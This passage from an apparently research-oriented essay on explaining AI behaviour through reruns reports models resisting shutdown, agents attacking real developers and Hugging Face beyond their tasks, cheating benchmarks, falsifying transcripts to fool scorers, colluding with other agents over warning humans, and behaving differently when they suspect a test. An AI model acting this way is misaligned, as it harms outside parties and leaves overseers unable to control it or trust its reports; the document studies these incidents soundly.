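The following week, the clinic's manager has a second sheet. It has a diagnosis column too, and this time the sender's name, "Northside Diabetes Clinic", also reveals the illness. She tries four versions, again with invented counts:

| Diagnosis column | Sender's name | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Reveals the illness | 28 |
| Removed | Reveals the illness | 27 |
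| Present | Neutral | 26 |
| Removed | Neutral | 2 |

Someone who tested only one change at a time would conclude that neither clue mattered, since differences of one or two refusals in 30 runs mean nothing. In fact, either clue alone is enough to cause a refusal, which is called overdetermination. The manager's result was sound for the first sheet, but it didn't hold for a sheet with a second clue.

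With ten possible clues, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 30 times would take more than 30,000 runs. Testing the clues individually takes far fewer. Deleting one clue at a time shows which are necessary for the refusal, as both parameter names were for Gemma's error. Removing all ten and restoring only one at a time shows which are enough by themselves. With the full and empty versions included, this takes 22 versions, or 660 runs. It could miss a more complicated pattern, such as one where any two of the ten clues are enough.

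Karvonen and colleagues let their agent change several factors at once, but they exclude these edits from the data they use to evaluate explanations because it is hard to tell which change mattered. With the second sheet, that rule would discard the only edit that worked and keep two that seemed to make no difference. Their results therefore provide little evidence about overdetermined behaviour.

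### Predicting a rerun

An overseer who understands why a model refused should be able to predict what it will do with a different sheet. The degree to which an explanation makes such predictions possible is called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) splits it into two measures. *Precision* is the share of predictions that are correct, counting only the altered inputs for which the explanation supports a prediction. *Generality* is higher when those inputs are more varied.

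If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because most people there don't eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of readers' inferences from an explanation that matched the model's actual answers. It was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-4 and its predecessor, both long outdated. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise.

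A predictor may be right even without the explanation, so newer tests, such as those by Mayne and colleagues and in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), measure how much the explanation improves the predictor's accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15, and excluded claims in between. The gap guards against sampling error. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the measured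 rate would change by 50 points by chance less than once in 7,000 comparisons.

In some conditions, the predictor could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The scores below are based on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
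|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, the researchers got the same result when they studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, and when they varied how much Opus could request from each tool.

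The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The researchers checked this for the natural-language autoencoder, using 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. They found an output stating that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of those claims (0.6%).

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer, that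 changing the default would make a difference.

### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run these edits doesn't need to predict their results. They use the prediction task as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test without saying so. They take failure on the easier task as a bad sign for the harder one. On data from a reasoning model, the tools didn't help even with the claims that had left the predictor unsure. This counts against the objection that the tools have little to add only because a good reader often finds the cause in the transcript.

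The researchers also excluded every method that intervenes on the prompt or the activations, because such a method could come close to running the experiment itself. Their result therefore isn't evidence against methods such as suppressing a refusal direction. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes another method they would have had to exclude. That method trains a small module to edit the activations so that the model, still reading the original prompt, gives each next token the probability it would have had under the altered prompt.

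This exclusion leaves the best possible score unknown, because some results may be impossible to predict without a rerun. Karvonen and colleagues add that all three tools read activations, and that explaining causes may require access to the model's weights or circuits.

### Training models to predict their own reruns

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two Qwen models their own transcripts and trained them to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using roughly 37,000 examples for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, where they did about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the same transcripts. Some of these investigations used transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool rather than from ordinary users. The models also got better at saying whether a planted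 hint had changed their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints. Earlier training of this kind had carried over only to closely related tasks, such as a different format of hint.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. This seems at odds with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, though the two studies used very different tasks.

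Even after training, when a user's stated opinion had changed the larger model's verdict on a moral question, the model said so only 11% of the time. Training the models to explain themselves in their own words produced explanations that helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the models confidently proposed specific edits that often did not work. The manager can best use a model's prediction to choose which edit to try first.

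### Edits that change more than one thing

Few prompt edits are clean enough to count as interventions in Woodward's sense. Deleting the diagnosis column removes medical information, but it also shortens the sheet, changes its layout and takes away particular words.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, which should have made no difference, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. By this measure, the gender swap had about the same effect as the paraphrase, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is biased.

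Their remedy is to compare every edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. An earlier study of medical decisions had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they applied this comparison to it, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, because the changes there ran consistently in one direction.

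The manager can apply the same logic by deleting a harmless column of similar length, such as the patients' postcodes. If the model still refuses about 27 times in 30, the length and layout of the sheet probably weren't responsible.

An edit may also leave the behaviour unchanged because it is unnatural, even if the edited part is a real cause. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models' reasoning in scenarios where they sometimes blackmailed someone or reported wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had almost no effect on what the models did, often because the models ignored or soon contradicted them. Replacement sentences that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

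### Confusion or self-preservation?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about what a rerun with reworded instructions showed. The nonprofit Palisade Research had found that some leading models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, even when explicitly told not to (*Help keep AI under human control*, 2025). In its experiment, an agent requests simple maths problems one by one. Partway through, the agent receives a warning that its next request will shut down the machine, which would prevent it from finishing.

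Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction mattered more. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions:

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow it | 84% |
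| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so the 93% of runs in which Gemini didn't comply include many where it tried to submit its answers early or save its work instead of sabotaging the script.

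If Gemini had resisted out of a strong wish to survive, the threat to wipe it should have brought the resistance back, and finishing the task shouldn't have ended the resistance. The results therefore count against a strong survival drive, though a clear order could still have overridden a weaker one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this and conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference.

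Their decisive edit also changed two things. It gave the shutdown precedence and told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs Gemini had stopped without making a request. Under their strict definition, the second change could explain part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and some models still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with o4-mini, found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's, though zero in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. It also notes Palisade's finding that models resisted more when the order to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt. That is hard to attribute to confusion,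 because the system prompt normally carries more authority than a user's message. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that explicit instructions had reduced but not eliminated resistance in simulated trials with a robot.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because Palisade describes the models as resisting to pursue their goals, not to survive. The remaining question is whether the models were confused or determined to finish the task. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that a model may well understand that a shutdown would keep it from finishing, and resist for that reason until a clear order outweighs its drive to finish. Rewording the instructions would end the resistance in either case.

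So the reruns explain why Gemini resisted under one wording and complied under another, but not why it resisted rather than giving way when the wording left room for doubt. Developers need to know that too. If the cause is confusion, clearer instructions will help in general. If it is a strong tendency to finish the task, developers may need a separate instruction for every obstacle that a model might try to get round.

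### Models that suspect a test

Gemini's reasoning traces suggest another explanation, which is that the clearer instructions may have worked by making the scenario look less like a puzzle. Without an advance instruction to allow a shutdown, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs. With the instruction, far fewer runs were non-compliant, but the model considered this possibility in 89% of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had Gemini itself classify the traces and checked a sample by hand. They compare its situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that this is part of the puzzle.

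Staff at Palisade Research reply that harder maths problems made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the easy ones revealed that it was a test. But Palisade expects behaviour to become a less reliable guide to motives as models get better at recognising evaluations. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically, and to examine the internals of open models.

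The manager could run into the same problem. To avoid sending 40 patients dozens of test emails, she might replace their addresses with made-up ones ending in "example.com". The model could then detect the test and send the diagnoses, and she would wrongly conclude that the column was no longer a problem. It would be safer to keep the real addresses and have her engineer disconnect the email tool in a way that gives the model the same input as on an ordinary day.

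### Reruns against the six tests

| Test | One edit, run many times | Several edits, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Names the foil | Yes, if she counts every outcome and not just refusals | The same |
| Cites a difference-maker | Yes, unless two causes are each enough | Yes, including sets of causes |
| Is faithful | Partly: it shows that the edit mattered, but not how | Better, since further edits can rule out rival accounts |
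| Holds over a stated range | No, only for this prompt and model version | Yes, for the cases tried |
| Bears on the decision | Yes for changing a prompt, little for retraining | The same |
| The overseer can check it | Yes, while the same model version is available | Yes, but at greater cost |

Reruns do better on these tests than attribution scores, internal findings or stated reasons, and they can check all three. The manager can stop once the reminders go out reliably, but the developer still needs to know which part of the training made the model so cautious about diagnoses, and he can't learn that by editing the prompt.

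## How well were the agent incidents of 2026 explained?

Investigators of the serious agent incidents of 2026 used much the same methods as the clinic's engineer. They read reasoning traces, questioned the models and reran them with details changed. But their job was harder. An agent may work for a day or more before it does anything alarming, so the cause could lie in any of a great many steps. Investigators also can't let an agent attack a real company again, so they rerun it in simulations, which the model may recognise as simulations.

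### A developer who wasn't part of the test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

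In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the developer a "persona", as if AISI had invented the developer for the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model attacked rather than leaving the developer alone because it thought there was nobody to harm. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. They had shared findings while they worked, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

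In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the innocent explanation with reruns. When a model's working text outgrows the available space on a long task, the software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

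With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. Learning that the developer was real therefore made no difference to whether it attacked, so the innocent explanation fails.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. They stress that Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming. But the drop from 25 attacks in 25 runs without the ban matters more for explaining the incident, and it is far too large to be due to chance. So one well-supported explanation of why the model attacked rather than stopped is that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

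This resembles the dispute over Gemini and the shutdown script, where a clear order also ended most of the resistance. The developer is left with the same problem, because operators can't write a ban for every stranger an agent might find it useful to attack.

### Bad reasons, or no reasons?

Mythos 5 would describe an attack as harmful and then carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models whether a real person would come to harm, and found this pattern in six of them. When they asked instead whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed it clearly.

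The gap has at least two possible explanations. The model may think about harm only when someone asks, or it may think about harm while working and argue the worry away. Both seem to happen. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. That reasoning often came with a statement that the target or the environment was simulated.

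Järviniemi and colleagues put most weight on the second explanation, "motivated reasoning". They think Mythos 5 leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. Their main evidence is a list of 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also keep. In 34%, it made the circular argument that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the developer must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

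All 15 arguments support the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the developer was real. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. Because the developer was real, arguments for that conclusion had good evidence to draw on, so a merely careless reasoner would also have made most of its mistakes when arguing that the developer was simulated. A better test would use a task that is easier to finish if the target is real. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments that the target was real, carelessness would no longer explain the pattern.

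Two other findings support the researchers' case. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably isn't the cause. It also increasingly described the developer as simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

The distinction affects the remedy. If the model never thinks about harm, an instruction to consider who might get hurt could be enough. If it thinks about harm but argues the worry away, the same instruction would produce another excuse. Researchers could help distinguish the two cases with another rerun in which they ask Mythos 5 partway through whether the developer is real, leave its answer in its working text, and see whether it continues.

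Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the tendency came from training that favoured finishing the task over reading the evidence correctly. They call their support for this "relatively indirect" because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had at first accepted the innocent explanation for incidents in its own tests. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this account and conceded that Claude's own statements had been too little evidence for firm claims about its beliefs.

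The models' behavior was more excusable in these incidents than in AISI's test. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

For the new assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the traces, asked the models follow-up questions, examined activations and reran the models from chosen points with edited evidence. They named two causes, *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*, by which they mean pressing on with a task even when this could lead to harm. They studied three of the incidents in depth, and the reruns gave a different result for each model:

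| Model | What it said about its target | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Clearer signs of reality hardly mattered; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company, but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less common |
| An internal research model | First a replica, then real | In the incident, it stopped on seeing its mistake; in most reruns, it carried on |

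"Recklessness" applies to all three, so it can't explain why they responded differently. The most useful explanation in the assessment is in the row for Opus 4.7. It identifies the specific assumption that the company was a permitted target, and a change that would often have prevented the attack. An operator can act on that by listing the permitted targets.

The row for the research model shows why a comparison with a single well-behaved agent can mislead. The reruns suggest that this model stopped partly by luck, but someone who read only the original transcript would conclude that it stopped because it recognised that the situation was real.

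Like many prompt edits, the comparison Anthropic used as evidence of bias may have changed two things at once. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies were much more likely to take it as coming from a real system. But removing the earlier context may also have removed the false statement that there was no internet access. The examination of activations added little, since it only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or at odds with it.

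Anthropic also examined the training records, which AISI couldn't access, and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic infers that its training environments don't directly encourage biased reasoning. That inference counts somewhat against AISI's suspicion but doesn't rule it out, since a model could learn to reason this way at an earlier stage and continue to do so.

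### Better training, or better at spotting a test?

To find out whether the behaviour went beyond one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked in the reasoning traces for the main reason when it didn't:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
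|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. If the traces are right, an easier opportunity could lead GPT-5.5, but not Opus 5.5, to attack. An overseer choosing between them couldn't learn this from the percentages.

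Anthropic's newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, and Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI can't rule out that awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in just 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI attributes the improvement to this awareness while Anthropic attributes it to better training, but AISI doesn't go that far.

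In September, Anthropic based its case for training on a separate evaluation of biased reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among its production models, and adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the rate. The company called the link to its newest models a hypothesis.

In Anthropic's simulation of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in roughly 30%. But Mythos 5.1 made only one attempt in AISI's 300 runs. The two tests differ in many ways, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither can be taken as Mythos 5.1's overall rate of misbehavior.

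Two kinds of suspicion may have opposite effects on a model's behavior. A model may feel free to attack if it thinks the world is simulated, since nobody would get hurt, but it has a reason to behave if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. In AISI's reruns of the original incident, suspicion of an alignment test generally led models not to attack.

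To decide between training and awareness, one could look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of an alignment test. Suppose there were 60 such runs among Mythos 5.1's 300 (the 60 is invented). If awareness were the whole explanation, the model should have attacked in about 36 of those 60, as Mythos 5 would have. It attacked once in all 300, so training, or some other difference between the models, would have to account for much of the improvement.

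Sorting the runs by what Mythos 5 wrote can miss suspicions it didn't voice. It voiced suspicion in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. Researchers would therefore also need to change what the model suspects. They could tell Mythos 5 outright that it was taking an alignment test and see whether its 60% figure fell sharply. They could also put Mythos 5.1 in a setting realistic enough to raise no suspicion, or suppress its internal signs of suspicion.

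They need both halves, because training and awareness might each be enough to prevent an attack, like the clinic's column and its rule against mass email. If Mythos 5.1 still behaved well without suspicion, that would be good news about its training, but it wouldn't show that awareness had no effect in the original runs. Only Anthropic can run the most direct experiment, retraining the model without the added alignment exercises. It would then have to check that those exercises hadn't just taught the model to recognise tests.

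### What METR and Redwood agreed to ask

The Hugging Face incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a place where they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

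METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
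6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three topics from METR's own framework: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

None of the seven questions includes a foil, meaning something the agents could have done instead. That is reasonable for establishing what happened, but for anyone deciding what to do about such agents, it also matters why they cheated rather than stopping and why they joined the attack rather than warning a human.

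### Why cheat rather than stop?

METR's answer to the seventh question comes closest to explaining the cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task searches widely for another way to pass, and this search led many agents to the message board. The instructions clearly stated which method the agents had to use and warned that others would fail, so the cheating wasn't caused by a misunderstanding of the rules.

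The impossibility of a task explains well why an agent cheated rather than solving the task honestly, but not why it cheated rather than reporting that the task was impossible. It fails Lewis's test for the second question because it would have been just as much a part of the causal history if the agent had reported the problem.

METR's numbers support the same point. Tens of thousands of agents ran. If roughly 30% of them had impossible tasks, then thousands did, and most of those never used the main board. Some may have cheated by other means, and METR studied only agents that had used the board. The agents also ran on different models and had different budgets. Still, OpenAI could compare agents that had the same model and the same impossible task but ended differently, without new runs, using records it presumably still has.

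The investigation does better on the narrower question of why the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than submitting an answer. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They held back because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. METR concludes that this mattered more to them than stealing solutions, the motive given in earlier accounts.

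As far as METR understands, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. This explanation cites a belief and has a clear foil. It also predicts that agents who knew how the scorer worked would have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. Correcting the belief would therefore hardly solve OpenAI's problem, since the agents would still cheat and no one would see it.

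### Why join rather than warn a human?

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

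Both reasons help explain why an agent would join the others rather than carry on alone, but they explain less well why it wouldn't warn a human instead. An agent with a general wish to help could have helped OpenAI's staff by reporting the attack, so an explanation must also show why the other agents' wishes counted for more. One researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and METR notes that the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Either could explain why, but testing the suggestion about training was outside the agreed scope.

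The most informative comparison would be with an agent that read the same messages and declined. Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents didn't quickly join, and not all of those would qualify. An agent that was busy with another project or about to run out of budget doesn't count as having declined. A real refusal would be worth studying closely, alongside an agent of the same model that had the same task and joined. Several agents on the board did have identical tasks. Whatever the two agents shared, including the impossible task and most of their training, couldn't explain why only one joined. The remaining possible explanations would be what each had read, what it had already done, and chance.

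The hardest thing to determine is whether an agent's behavior was due to chance. Anthropic reran its research model and found that stopping had been the exception. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun an agent that declined to attack Hugging Face, because METR had no access to HPIM. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well.

This is a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but it means every explanation of HPIM's motives relies on what the model wrote at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol remains available, so investigators could put it in a simulation of the board and vary the messages, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

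### A record that the agents had edited

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contain false entries, in which an agent appears to run one command but runs another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and METR can't rule out subtler ones. In these cases, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They showed little interest in altering their reasoning traces, so the evidence about their motives is probably more reliable than the evidence about their actions.

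METR's investigators couldn't read most of this record themselves. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, and the team had six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied.

The investigators also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved.

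Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested new monitors that read reasoning traces. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's own exercises, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In the Hugging Face case, this weakness would make the agents' motives look better than they were. A sympathetic summary such as "an inclination to help their peers" therefore deserves a check by a human reader.

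OpenAI also influenced what METR published. It limited direct quotations from the reasoning traces to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators said they had considered how their report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

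### OpenAI's account and the critics

In its own report, which drew in part on METR's work, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and took it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. This explains why the attack succeeded, but not why the agents attempted it. Why it succeeded is the right question for whoever has to secure the next experiment, because better isolation works whatever the agents' motives are. But OpenAI also called for sustained investment in alignment, and the motives matter for that work.

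OpenAI said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. If using them improved the agents' scores, training may have rewarded the behaviour. The agreed terms prevented METR from looking into this, which lends some support to the complaint that the investigation couldn't cover how the activity arose.

Another critic went further and concluded that the agents had chosen loyalty to other AI agents over loyalty to humans. There is some support for this, since agents volunteered, for the group's benefit, for experiments that could wreck their own tasks. But the sacrifice was often small, because the recruiters looked for volunteers with little to lose. Many volunteers had nearly used up their budgets, and one recruiter reminded an agent that it had already seen its flag, which the agents believed meant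 it could no longer pass.

Researchers could test the critic's reading against the existing transcripts. If loyalty made the difference, agents that still had a good chance of passing should have volunteered about as often as agents that had no chance. If the agents with a good chance seldom volunteered, the agents' own prospects explain more than loyalty does.

### Marking the explanations

The table applies the six tests to the main explanation of each kind of behaviour.

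| Test | Mythos 5 attacked because of motivated reasoning (AISI) | Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed permission (Anthropic) | Newer Claude models improved through training (Anthropic) | Agents cheated because their tasks were impossible (METR) | Agents joined in to help their peers (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the foil | Yes, stopping | Yes, holding off | Yes, older models | No, and it fits "rather than solve it honestly" best | No, and it fits "rather than work alone" best |
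| Cites a difference-maker | Not shown; the explicit ban is one | Yes | Partly | Not for cheating rather than stopping | Untested |
| Is faithful | Uncertain, since carelessness could look similar | Probably, as the trace and the reruns agree | Uncertain while awareness remains a rival | Probably, for part of the story | Uncertain, as it rests on traces that a model helped to select |
| Holds over a stated range | Yes, for cybersecurity exercises | One incident | No, rates differ greatly between tests | Yes, for this benchmark | Yes, for this board in July |
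| Bears on the decision | Yes for a developer, though it suggests no specific fix | Yes, state the permitted targets | Yes, for deciding whether to trust a release | Yes for repairing the benchmark, not the agents | Little, without its origin in training |
| The overseer can check it | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, with access to the model | Only Anthropic can retrain | Partly, from existing records | Not by rerunning HPIM |

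Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the Claude columns. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own exercises. It has also signed an agreement that lets METR investigate all four of its incidents, see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and hear confidential information from Anthropic staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

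## What can a correct contrastive answer leave out?

METR couldn't say how training had made the agents ready to attack Hugging Face, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. Even if everything METR found is true, OpenAI would still need that answer to know what to retrain.

The clinic's manager could be in a similar position. Suppose her reruns leave no doubt that the diagnosis column made the model refuse rather than send the reminders. She still doesn't know how the model came to treat such columns that way, what it will do with other files, or whether it was right to refuse. Giving the answer to everyone is also risky, because it shows people who want to get round the model's refusals what would have changed its response. Choosing a different foil solves some of these problems but not others.

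### What set off the refusal, and what prepared it

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a house whose garage door opens when the day gets warm. The warmth is the *triggering cause* because it bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. A visitor might still wonder why the thermostat runs the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or wired it up as a joke. Whatever made the system respond to warmth in this way is the *structuring cause*.

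In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske applies the distinction between triggering and structuring causes to a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Nobody programmed the clinic's model to refuse in that sense, so his example of a trained rat is closer. The rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. After enough rewards, the light triggers pressing, and the history of rewards explains why it does. Similarly, the diagnosis column triggered the refusal, and training explains why such a column leads this model to refuse.

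The question about structure is itself contrastive. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat's structuring cause as whatever led it to turn on the heater rather than the washing machine. So to ask about origin, the manager has to change both the fact and the foil. Her fact changes from "the model refused on Tuesday" to "diagnosis columns lead the model to refuse," and her foil becomes "diagnosis columns lead the model to ask."

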